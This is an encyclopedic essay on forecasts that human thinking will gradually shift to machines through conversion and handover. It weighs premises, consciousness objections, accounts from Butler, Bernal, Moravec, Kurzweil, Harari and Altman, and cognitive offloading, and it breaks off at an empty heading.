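# The gradual transition from biological to non-biological intelligence, driven by human motives

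## The claim, its premises and its terms

The gradual transition from biological to non-biological intelligence is a proposed future in which machines, or people who have made themselves partly machine, come to do most of the thinking that human brains do now. Those who expect it usually hold that ordinary desires for ease, pleasure, status and a longer life are enough to make people take each step, so nobody has to plan or impose the change.

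The idea belongs mainly to futurology and to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to push human abilities past their present limits. Writers since the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler have described the change as a series of stages. They disagree about whether to welcome it, but the claim itself is only a forecast of what people will do if they go on wanting roughly what they want now. *Blind Upon the Eve of Apotheosis* (2018), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, says that forecasters can do little more than identify incentives and guess at the trends they will produce.

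Biological intelligence is the thinking that living nervous systems do, chiefly human brains. Non-biological intelligence is the thinking that engineered hardware and software do, whether or not the software began as a copy of somebody's mind. In both definitions, "thinking" refers only to what a system can do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence this way in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, borrowing Legg and Hutter's definition of it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that standard a route planner thinks a little, whether or not it feels anything.

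A posthuman is a being, made by humans or descended from them, whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. (Critical theorists use the word differently, for a critique of the idea of "the human".) A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, or writes signals to it, and links it to a computer. Whole brain emulation, which nobody has achieved for a human brain, would be a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does.

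A phase is a period in which many people are adopting one kind of step, and it is defined by what they adopt and why. Emerj, which publishes on AI in business, gave an example in a 2022 essay on human drives in which the motive stays the same but what people adopt changes twice. It expected people to satisfy their need for novelty with better and better content feeds, then with AI-generated virtual worlds tuned to a desired mood, and then, perhaps between 2035 and 2055, with devices that stimulate the brain directly.

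### The argument

Set out in full, the claim has five premises.

1. Capacity: non-biological systems can extend the functions of human minds or take them over.
2. Motive: at each stage, taking the next step serves some existing desire better than declining it does.
3. Linkage: each step makes the next one easier, more wanted or costlier to refuse.
4. No halt: neither law, custom nor satisfied desire stops the series.
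5. Pace: the steps come slowly enough that human choices set the course.

Conclusion: most thinking becomes non-biological, through stages that people chose.

The conclusion concerns the end of a long series of steps, so the premises have to hold at every step, not just on average. If there were twenty steps, and people had a 95 per cent chance of taking each one regardless of what had gone before, they would reach the end only about 36 per cent of the time. Linkage between the steps raises that probability, because taking one step is supposed to make the next more likely. The probability is also higher because only a lasting refusal stops the series, and a step that one generation declines may still be open to later ones.

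"Most thinking" is also ambiguous. Calculators and computers do nearly all the world's arithmetic, but this hasn't made the people who use them posthuman. If thinking were measured by volume of computation, machines could do most of it while human life stayed much as it is. The claim is interesting only if "most thinking" includes the thinking that determines what happens to people, such as which treatment a patient gets or whom a firm hires.

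The conclusion's last words, "that people chose", depend on the premises about motive and pace. Without the pace premise, thinking might still become mostly non-biological, but human decisions would have had little effect on the outcome.

### Conversion and handover

Human thinking could give way to machine thinking in two ways. In conversion, people replace or extend parts of their own brains and bodies. In handover, people pass tasks, decisions and relationships to AI systems that are separate from any person.

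One example is the wish to get somewhere without getting lost. A paper map stores the layout of the streets, but the traveller still has to find her position, pick a route and remember the turns. Satellite navigation does all three, while she still drives and can ignore the directions. A self-driving car does the driving too, so she only has to choose a destination. Each step serves the same desire somewhat better than the one before, without implanting anything in her brain.

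A hypothetical implant could give her a faultless sense of direction, so that she knew her way across a strange city as well as she knows her way around her own kitchen. It would satisfy the same desire as the car, but it would do so by changing her into someone who does not get lost, rather than by giving her a tool she is lost without.

Figures on how many people ride in self-driving cars are evidence about handover, but almost no evidence about how many would accept brain surgery. If anything, the cars weaken the case for a navigation implant, because by the time one came to market, they would already meet the same desire without surgery. Handover and implants can compete to satisfy the same desire.

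Some cases fit both categories. An implant that only relayed directions from a company's server could count as conversion, because the device is inside the body, or as handover, because the route-finding happens on the server. A reasonable test is what the traveller can still do when the company switches the server off.

### What people want and what spreads anyway

A motive is something a person wants. A selection pressure is the tendency for things that survive, spread or out-earn their rivals to become common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Forecasts of the transition often move from one to the other without distinguishing them.

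The Emerj essay states the motive premise in a strong form: when a faster way of meeting a need appears, people adopt it, including people who had said they never would. The essay bases this on the theory that people do not want the things they ask for, only the satisfaction of underlying needs and drives. It applies the theory even to someone on an internet forum whose father had died ten days earlier and who wished to have him back, holding that this person does not really want the father.

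If that is right, any substitute that meets the need better will do, including a machine. But it seems at least as natural to say that some people want the father and not a feeling, in which case no improvement in the substitute would make them more willing to accept it.

Selection pressure operates whatever theory of desire one holds. Suppose one haulage firm cuts its costs by using software to plan its routes. Its rivals copy it or lose their contracts, and some years later every surviving firm uses software to plan routes, including those whose owners preferred a human dispatcher.

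Competition can also act through people's wants, which makes the distinction harder to apply. Someone who takes an implant to keep her job does want the job. One test is whether she would still want the implant if nobody else had one. A companion essay from Emerj calls cognitive enhancement and brain-computer interfaces both inevitable and crucial for collective survival. The survival argument doesn't imply that anyone would enjoy having them.

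The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made competition part of his forecast of a technological singularity, a point past which technology changes human life beyond recognition. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would offer such an advantage to whoever built them first that people would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini think that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The more competition drives the transition, the less accurate it is to say that people chose its stages.

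### What would count as evidence

Capacity is the most directly testable premise, at least for handover, because we can give a machine the task and see whether it does it well enough. Conversion is harder to test because a device has to do part of a living brain's work, and the person has to still be there afterwards.

The useful evidence about people's motives is what they do when a new option is available and they can still practically decline it. Emerj cites mobile phones, online shopping and social media, which many people dismissed before adopting them. These examples are a fair reason to distrust anyone who says "I would never", but they are weak support for the premise because all three technologies succeeded. A proper test would list everything that promised a faster way to meet some need, including the failures, and count how many caught on.

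Linkage is a causal claim, so the order of events alone cannot establish it. Satellite navigation came before self-driving cars, but showing that one led to the other would require further evidence, for example that drivers who rely on navigation are more willing to let a car drive itself, or that digital maps made for navigation made self-driving cars cheaper to build.

The no-halt premise is that the transition will never halt, which no finite record can prove. The best available substitute for proof is the history of how long refusals lasted and whether they held when people strongly wanted what was being refused.

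People tend to estimate the pace of the transition from growth curves, which have a poor record as evidence. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that growth processes level off in an S-shape, fitted such a curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected users to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92 per cent and still rising. They are just as critical of people who extend exponential curves indefinitely.

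Their own framework compares the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that multiply as technology becomes more complex, with the growth of the innovations (I) that clear them. If B > I, progress stagnates. If B = I, it continues at a steady rate. If B < I, each innovation makes the next one easier and growth runs away. The pace premise fits best around the middle of that range. Under stagnation, the series may stall before most thinking has become non-biological, and under runaway growth, the steps may arrive faster than anyone can decide about them. Fight Aging! expects slower progress than enthusiasts would like, partly because organisational matters take time.

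### The objection from biology

Sceptics most often attack the premise about capacity, suggesting that only living things may be able to be intelligent, or that only living things may be able to be conscious. These two objections weaken the case for different routes to non-biological intelligence.

Fisher and Severini associate the objection about intelligence with the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn. If intelligence can arise only from biological evolution, then "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer, and the only way to get more intelligence is to augment living brains with non-biological aids. Taken strictly, this rules out the conclusion by definition, but it does very little to stop people from handing work over to machines. Searle distinguished strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, from weak AI, which Hildt (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*,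 describes as the assumption that machines only simulate thought. A person who gives her tax return to a machine wants the return to be correct. If it is, the machine has done the job in place of a human, even if it only simulates thinking about tax.

Fisher and Severini raise the frame problem, the difficulty of telling relevant from irrelevant information without an endless list of rules. If machines could not do that, people would have to keep doing the tasks that depend on it. This is a doubt about what machines can do, so trials can settle it task by task without anyone deciding what intelligence really is.

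Consciousness matters far more for conversion. A system is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. Computational functionalism is the view that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness. Biological naturalism ties consciousness to living systems, or to specific biological mechanisms. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, functionalists take consciousness to be independent of the material that realises it, and biological naturalists deny this. Transhumanists generally side with the functionalists, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology they go further and hold that the mind reduces to information.

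The standard argument for conversion is gradual replacement, which *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists among the reasons to think digital minds are possible. If a conscious brain's parts were replaced with artificial ones, a few at a time, while its functional organisation stayed the same, it would be hard to say which replacement would end experience.

Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, replies that even the first swap is impossible. Designers chose to separate software from hardware in computers, but brains show no such division. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste. A perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism, and silicon is not suited to one.

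This is a good argument against perfect replacement, but it is less clear whether conversion requires perfection. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide biological naturalism into two types. One of these, Type B, is the view that living tissue can process information in ways that machines cannot match. That is testable, but its defenders have to show both that the feature is unique to biology and that it matters for consciousness. Weather is chaotic and continuous, and digital models cannot follow its exact course, yet they capture a great deal of how storms form and move. Seth's example of waste-clearing neurons suggests a real difference between neurons and chips, but it doesn't show that a person's experience depends on that difference. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point, that a simulated process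 can differ physically from a biological one and still do a similar job.

Under Type A, machines could in principle do all the brain's information processing and would still lack consciousness because they are made of the wrong material. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this. They imagine a patient in whom a chip replaces a part of the brain crucial for consciousness and processes information exactly as the old tissue did. The patient reports the same experiences and passes the same tests as before, yet under Type A the experiences may be gone. They also mention a real case in which researchers evoked simple visual experiences in a blind patient through electrodes in the visual cortex, and knew they had succeeded because the patient said so. This case is encouraging for devices that extend a brain, but it is weaker evidence about replacing one because the electrodes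 were sending signals to living cortex.

Many biological naturalists do not claim that carbon is essential. Seth allows that life might take other forms, and thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Milinkovic and Aru's proposal that consciousness may require a biological style of computation, which ties processing at every scale to the system's use of energy. Under their proposal, engineers could perhaps build this kind of computation in other materials. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts Seth with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life is computational. If any of these views is right, conversion is possible, but ordinary digital chips may be the wrong material for it.

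Handover can proceed while all this stays unresolved because it requires only performance, whereas conversion also requires the person to survive. *"Being You. A New Science of Consciousness" by Anil Seth* (Lundh, 2026) recounts a thought experiment from Seth's book in which someone offers to replace your brain with a machine that never decays and seems, from the outside, equal to it in every way. That would be enough for your employer, but you would benefit only if you survived the replacement. Even if the machine were conscious, you might not have survived, since it could in principle be somebody else.

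The biology objection might be true without stopping anyone from converting. If the loss of consciousness left every report and test unchanged, as with Klatzmann and Doerig's patient, people who had already converted would keep recommending the procedure. Conversion would spread, but the motive premise would fail, because a replacement that the person does not survive does not fulfill their wish to live longer.

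## Accounts of the stages from Samuel Butler to the present

In the 1860s and 1870s, Samuel Butler wrote the earliest accounts of the transition, which include both routes, conversion and handover. Later writers described different technologies, added dates and attributed the transition to different desires.

### Butler: successors or extra limbs

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, in June 1863. He described machines as descending from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best. They also give machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He thought humans would eventually become to machines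 what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than they were in the wild.

Butler gave no date and called the outcome "simply a question of time". His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how seriously to take a letter that looks forward to the marriage of two steam engines, but the process it describes doesn't depend on the joke. People bring about a successor without wanting one, because they want better watches.

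The letter was the first part Butler wrote of what became *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machinery. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded people to do it. In the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's author fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He reckons that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, while machines have made their great strides in the last thousand.

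In a later chapter, *The Machines*, Butler describes people who see the change coming and don't mind. They expect it to be so gradual that it will never shock anyone's sense of what is due to humanity. They think most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and that the revolution is ten thousand or a hundred thousand years away.

The treatise's author finds this acquiescence disgraceful but doesn't deny that people are prone to it. He adds two pressures. Steam power has let the population grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would leave more people than society could feed. And anyone who neglects machinery loses out to competitors who don't. By 1872, Butler had already combined the premises about motive and linkage with selection pressure in one argument. In his story, though, the no-halt premise fails because the Erewhonians read the argument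 and stop.

Another Erewhonian replies that machines are only limbs outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view people have been converting themselves since somebody first picked up a stick, motivated by "the prospect of advantage". He worries that their bodies might wither until a man was nothing but soul and mechanism. His theory makes the transition look far less alarming, mainly by counting everything a person uses as part of that person. A passenger may doubt that a train is part of her when other people can cancel it.

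### Bernal: surgery at the end of a natural life

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal supposed that people would live in their own bodies for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, where an artificial system would supply it with fresh blood, and connect its nerves to new sense organs and limbs. After re-education, the patient would begin a second life of three hundred or perhaps a thousand years.

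In the next stage, electrical links join one brain to another. People first use them to exchange thoughts, and later leave them connected until several minds work as one. Such a compound mind could outlive all its original members by replacing them as they died. Finally, synthetic parts replace brain cells, and the Earth's original life dwindles until what remains is a curiosity.

A scientist has the first operation because he has broken his neck or his body has worn out, and he must give up either his body or his life. Bernal saw the objection that people could get all the extra power they needed from responsive machines outside an unaltered body. He granted that the first patients might perform worse than healthy people, but answered that they would still be better off than dead. That is a good answer for the dying, but for everyone else Bernal had to assume that the unaltered body would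 eventually hold people back however good their external machines were, and he gave little reason to believe it.

Bernal thought that human desires would probably do more than human abilities to decide whether these changes happened. A sounder psychology might show people how to be content with food, friendship, sex and singing, in which case the series would stop in a permanent golden age. Disgust might also stop it, and he admitted that he felt some himself when he imagined the bodily changes. Each change gives more power to the people making the changes, but faster change also provokes a more violent reaction, so the result depends on whether the power or the reaction grows faster. He observed that the mechanists had always won up to 1929.

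Bernal gave his scheme "about an even chance" and doubted that everyone would take part. Scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might transform themselves and move into space. The others would live pleasantly on Earth in a human zoo, managed so well that they never noticed. This would satisfy half of the transition claim, since machines or largely mechanical people would do the thinking that determined everyone's future, but the people left on Earth would have chosen none of the stages.

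Bernal himself identified a further difficulty for any forecast based on motives when he wrote that "in achieving it we become different; becoming different we desire something new". Present desires can explain why someone would have the first operation, but we can infer much less from them about what a brain in a cylinder would want next. Bernal expected people to take the physical steps without considering the mental effects, which might wreck the whole organism.

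### Moravec and Kurzweil: timetables

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to take over human work first, with people free to move their minds into machines if they wanted to. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a surgeon transferring a mind into a computer a little at a time. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, arriving about a decade apart starting in 2010, with minds roughly equal to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. In his account, firms adopt the robots because they are cheaper than staff. Once fully automated companies do all the work, humanity retires and lives on the taxes those companies pay.

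In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He regarded them as the children of our minds, and thought many people would transfer themselves into machines to seek immortality. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec considered the displacement of humanity desirable as well as inevitable.

In Moravec's account, different groups make the decisions at different stages. Employers choose to use robots, and everyone else receives a pension. People want a comfortable retirement, but retired people don't direct the firms they used to work for. After that point, what the machines do depends on competition among automated companies and on whatever laws still bind them.

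The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out a timetable for conversion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of people with their technology, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. In his account, human motives drive the merger. People first use genetic and nanoscale medicine to stay healthy. They then let microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels connect their neurons to computers, and the non-biological part of their thinking grows until it far exceeds the biological part.

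Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he also predicts that people will connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s. He bases this timeline on his "law of accelerating returns," which holds that information technology improves exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. The desire for health and ability explains why people accept the technology in his account, but he gets the dates by extrapolating past trends, not from those motives.

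### Harari and Altman: advice that turns into control

The historian Yuval Noah Harari described both routes in *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016), as possibilities rather than prophecies. He thought that people who no longer feared famine, plague and war would pursue health, happiness and power. They would change themselves through many small, ordinary decisions, often beginning with a medical treatment, until their descendants looked back and realized that they were no longer the same kind of animal.

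He divided the development of software into three stages, which he called oracle, agent and sovereign. An oracle gives advice when a person asks for it, an agent receives a goal and works out how to pursue it, and a sovereign makes the decisions. Navigation software starts as an oracle when a driver asks it for the quickest road, and becomes an agent when the car drives itself. It becomes a sovereign when so many drivers follow its advice that sending them all down the same clear street would jam it. The software then has to decide which drivers to tell about which road, though no individual driver asked it to.

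Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that the transition was already under way. He said that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He described people and algorithms as evolving together, since software influences people, who then build better software. He expected the next stage to be much stranger, and said people might "plug electrodes" into their brains or merely become close friends with a chatbot.

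Of these two versions of the merge, the electrodes would be conversion and the chatbot would be handover. Altman wants a merge in order to avoid a conflict between humans and a rival species. But he took part in the stage already under way because he found the internet addictive and the algorithms very hard to resist, which suggests that people may take a step in the transition without being glad of it.

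In a 2017 post, Sam Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075, and he thought it would probably come sooner than most people expected. In 2025, according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly". By May 2026 he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with the 2017 post, but the two statements do not strictly conflict, because tools can elevate people at one stage of a series that ends in their replacement. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expects a faster fusion of human and machine, because people will otherwise struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world.

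### Veitas and Weinbaum: a transition without a threshold

Each of these accounts has a recognisable next stage. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe one continuous transition that began about two and a half million years ago, when humans started making tools. They call it intelligence escaping the constraints of biology, and they think talk of a singularity shifts attention from the process to a single event.

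Their mechanism is a feedback loop. People build models of their surroundings and use them to change those surroundings, which creates new problems that require better models. Farming, for instance, gave people a reliable food supply, so settlements grew. The larger settlements needed storage, weather forecasts and a division of labour, and the knowledge people gained in providing these let them build still larger settlements. This is a clear case of linkage, because the first step creates the need for the second. But linkage is little evidence of direction, since the same loop would have produced more knowledge even if no thinking had moved out of human heads.

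Veitas and Weinbaum distinguish between acting to remove a danger or a lack and acting, when fairly content, to find something more interesting. They expect the balance to shift towards the second motive as technology brings abundance. Bernal feared that contented people might stop pursuing change, but on this theory they would continue because they wanted something more interesting.

The end point is vague. In their "post-biological stage" the line between natural and artificial blurs, and biological structures may survive, though technology shapes them more than natural evolution does. They don't think humanity is certain to reach this stage, and they see three possible paths: a collapse brought on by cascading disasters, a forceful attempt to control progress, and a flourishing expansion of intelligence. They also think that change may come faster than society can process information about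 it, so that people act on unreliable models.

### Two recent sequences

Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj, proposed the company's sequence from digital feeds through AI-made worlds to altered brains. He argues that AI will eventually close the brain's reward circuit. The motive is the same at every stage, but the last stage alters the nervous system, while a person can leave a virtual world with hers unchanged. The last stage therefore requires a different kind of consent.

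Richard Ngo's short story *The Gentle Romance* follows one man through the whole transition. He wears augmented-reality glasses for months before he switches on their AI assistant, comes to rely on it, and over a very long life leaves his biological body behind. His first motive is convenience, but attachment to others matters more as he goes on. The story is a useful check on the premise that human motives drive the transition, because Ngo has to give one person a reason for each step, while a forecaster can simply project a trend. As fiction, it is not evidence that anyone would behave this way.

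### Dick: selection without desire

Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science who served as NASA's chief historian, reached a similar end point, but his argument hardly relied on what people enjoy. In *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003), he asked what extraterrestrial civilisations much older than ours would be like. Because cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution, he expected culture to determine what intelligent beings became over such long periods.

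Dick's Intelligence Principle holds that maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argued that knowledge and intelligence help a society survive, so failing to improve them puts it at risk. A society that keeps improving them eventually reaches the limits of biological brains and moves to something better. Dick concluded that most old civilisations, if there are any, have probably become postbiological.

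The principle doesn't mention machines, so it leads to a postbiological future only if engineered systems can be improved further than brains can. It also requires competition. Selection among many rival societies can weed out those that stop improving, but a single civilisation covering a whole planet has no rivals and could stay as it is for a very long time. Dick would have to answer that natural dangers are enough to select against a society that stops improving. That may be true over millions of years, but it would not help predict the next hundred.

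### The accounts compared

| Account | Stages in order | Motive or pressure | Route | End point | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter to The Press, 1863 | Simple tools; self-regulating machines; machine supremacy | Usefulness to people, which selects the best machines | Handover | Humans as domestic animals | None |
| Treatise in *Erewhon* (*The Machines*), 1872 | Reliance on steam; dependence; gradual subjection | Cheaper food and clothing; competition | Handover | Subjection, unless people destroy the machines | Ten thousand years or more, say those who welcome it |
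| Reply in *Erewhon*, 1872 | Stick; spade; railway and other shared "limbs" | Advantage | Conversion, with the limbs outside the body | Perhaps only "soul and mechanism" | None |
| Bernal, 1929 | Natural life; brain in a cylinder; linked minds; synthetic brain parts | Escape from death, then greater capacity | Conversion | Compound minds in space, perhaps with a human zoo on Earth | None |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1999 | Four robot generations; human retirement; transfer of minds | Cheap labour, then immortality | Handover, with conversion optional | Machine descendants | 2010 to 2050 |
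| Dick, 2003 | Biological evolution; cultural evolution; postbiological intelligence | Survival value of intelligence | Either | Postbiological civilisation | None |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Better medicine; human-level AI; brains linked to the cloud | Health, longer life and ability | Conversion | Mostly non-biological people | 2029, the 2030s and 2045 |
| Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014 | One continuous process | Removing lacks, then growth | Both | A mixed post-biological society | Began 2.5 million years ago |
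| Harari, 2016 | Treatment, then upgrade; software as oracle, agent and sovereign | Health, happiness and power | Both | Upgraded humans or rule by algorithms | None firm |
| Altman, 2017 | Phones and feeds; co-evolution; closer merge | Habit, then avoiding conflict | Both | A merged species, or humans fading out | Others' guesses, 2025 to 2075 |
| Faggella, 2022 | Digital products; AI-made worlds; altered brains | Satisfaction of drives | Handover, then conversion | Minds with altered experience | Brain stimulation perhaps 2035 to 2055 |
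| Ngo's story | Assistant; growing reliance; life beyond the body | Convenience, then attachment | Both | Non-biological minds | None |

Writers most often give survival as the motive for conversion. Bernal, Moravec and Kurzweil all rely on it, and Harari lists it as one of three motives. For handover, writers more often cite cost and convenience, as Butler does with cheap clothing and Moravec with cheap labour. This difference makes sense, because people would want a much better reason to hand over their bodies than to hand over their accounts, which they might do to save an afternoon.

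Status plays a surprisingly small part in these accounts, given that wanting what the neighbours have is a familiar reason for buying machines. Butler jokes about it in *Erewhon*, where people rank one another by horsepower and only millionaires own a full set of limbs, but most of the later writers prefer grander motives.

The accounts disagree most sharply about pleasure. In Faggella's sequence, pleasure leads people from one stage to the next, while Bernal thought that enough pleasure might stop the progression. They differ over whether people who get what they want then look for a stronger satisfaction, and the answer may vary between food, company and entertainment.

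The accounts also differ on whether and when human-level AI arrives. Bernal's scheme had no thinking machines, so anyone who wanted more thinking done had to improve a brain. Moravec and Kurzweil both put human-level AI before most people merge with machines. In their accounts, a separate machine can do the thinking by then, so people have reason to change their own brains only to live longer, enjoy more or keep up.

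Butler's letter combines desire and selection. People want useful machines, and their wants determine which machines spread. The *Erewhon* treatise relies more on selection, since those who neglect machinery fall behind. Veitas and Weinbaum treat the growth of technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which selects for better models of the world, but they allow for free choice once people have enough. Dick's account relies on desire the least. Altman comes close to it in one sentence of *The Merge*, where he asserts that scientific advances eventually happen unless physics forbids them. If that were true, what people wanted would hardly matter. But the history of individual inventions can't support such a strong claim, because the advances that nobody ever made leave no record.

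### How the dated forecasts have done

Moravec's hardware forecast was largely accurate. In *Mind Children* he estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second, and expected that much power in a ten-million-dollar supercomputer before 2010 and in a thousand-dollar personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for roughly five million dollars in 2003. By 2017 a graphics card costing around 700 dollars could match that speed, at least on the calculations it was designed for.

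In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, Moravec forecast that by 2010 person-sized mobile robots with abilities like a lizard's would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No such machine was on the market in 2010. A year after the article, his timeline in *Robots* had only a small vacuum cleaner in 2010, one that maps the home, recharges itself and empties its own dustbag, and it moved the lizard-level "universal" robot to 2020. A fuller version of *Robots* adds machines with arms and the skills of a frog in 2015, and puts competence like that of larger mammals at 2030. Moravec had delayed the first useful stage by ten years, which left much less time for the stages after it.

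The vacuum cleaner arrived more or less as he described it. Models that mapped rooms were on sale by 2010, and in 2018 iRobot launched one that also emptied itself into its dock. The universal robot he predicted for 2020 did not appear that year. When the company 1X opened orders for a humanoid household robot in October 2025, it still planned to have human operators guide the machine remotely through chores it had not learned. It is too early to judge his predictions for 2040 and 2050.

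In 1988, Moravec argued that it is easier to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) also expected that computers might soon automate most informational needs while people still did construction, repair, cleaning and transport. That describes 2026 rather well, but it fits badly with his own sequence of robot minds, which goes from reptile to mammal to human. The paradox partly explains why language models were writing essays and computer programs before any household robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. The stages therefore came in a different order as well as on different dates, and an account that assumes each stage needs the one before it has to explain how machines skipped several.

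Kurzweil's record is similarly mixed. In 2005 he expected that early in the following decade supercomputers would reach ten thousand trillion calculations a second, which he estimated was enough to simulate the functions of a human brain. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011. He also expected a thousand dollars to buy the same power around 2020, but consumer graphics cards of that year were roughly three hundred times too slow on standard calculations. The gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

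Kurzweil's forecast for conversation looks much better than it did to most critics in 2005. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, people held five-minute text chats with a human and a language model at the same time and had to say which was which. They picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine will pass a harder version of this test, in which each judge questions the candidates for two hours. Five-minute chats cannot settle that bet, and neither test measures the whole range of human ability.

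His forecasts about bodies have been less accurate. He expected computers to disappear as separate objects by about 2010, with displays in people's glasses and electronics in their clothes. People bought smartphones instead. In the 2005 book he predicted that microscopic robots would be working inside the brain by the late 2020s. As of October 2026, nobody has put one to work among a living person's neurons. His forecasts for the 2030s could still prove right, but the technology meant to connect people's brains to the cloud has advanced less than machines that people can talk to.

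## Convenience and the handing over of tasks and decisions

People have taken up conversational AI faster than any implant, mostly because it saves them effort. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). This figure shows how many people use ChatGPT but little about how much they depend on it, because it counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who asks for marriage advice every night.

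Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a chatbot, to do part of a mental task. It matters to the transition if offloading one task leads people to offload more, and if they end up handing over decisions along with the work.

### How one delegation leads to the next

A Dutch exporter who writes to her French customers in French might start using a chatbot to draft her letters, saving her an hour a day. After some months with less practice, she would write more slowly and less well on her own. The chatbot would then save her more effort than it did at first, even if it hadn't improved. If a product came along that could also read and answer the customers' replies, she would compare it with her now slower French, and she would seem to lose little by handing over that work too. The change would look even easier because the software already had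 her files.

Suppose, for illustration, that her French loses 2 per cent of its remaining strength each month she delegates it, and that her customers would accept no less than 60 per cent of its original strength. After n months she has 0.98ⁿ of that strength, or about 48 per cent after three years. For the first two years she could stop using the tool whenever she liked, but from the twenty-sixth month her French would be too weak for her customers and she would need the tool.

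The result depends on the loss continuing at the same rate. If she lost 1 per cent a month, she would still have 70 per cent after three years and could still do without the tool. If she lost 5 per cent a month, she would have 16 per cent left. Skills may also level off, as swimming seems to. If her French never fell below 65 per cent, she would never need the tool.

Occasional practice also changes the result. Suppose she writes one letter a month unaided, and this recovers a tenth of the skill she has lost by then. If S is this month's skill, next month's is 0.98S + 0.1(1 − 0.98S), which settles at about 85 per cent. If the letter recovers only a fiftieth of the loss, she has about 62 per cent after three years and drops below 60 five months later. A monthly letter can therefore prevent dependence if it recovers enough of the loss, but writing it is the sort of tedious work she got the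 tool to avoid.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) formally models the same factors: a person's unaided ability, the fraction of demanding steps they outsource, and deliberate practice. It does not count using AI as outsourcing if the AI only tutors or checks and the person does the reasoning. The model also tracks work that a person has produced with AI but could not reproduce, verify or correct. For example, the exporter who has lost half her French might not notice that a draft promises a customer a discount.

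Delegation could lead to more delegation even if skills didn't fade. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds. Working unaided then feels harder, which makes delegating again more attractive. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students delegate, become less able to work alone and so delegate more. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the idea came from a survey of 299 students, and a survey can't show that anyone's ability fell.

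There is some evidence that people use AI for more kinds of tasks over time. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that six months after signing up, users send about 50 per cent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. Fading skills are one possible explanation, but people also discover what a product can do, and those who found it useless may have left before the six months were up.

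### Calculations, judgements and goals

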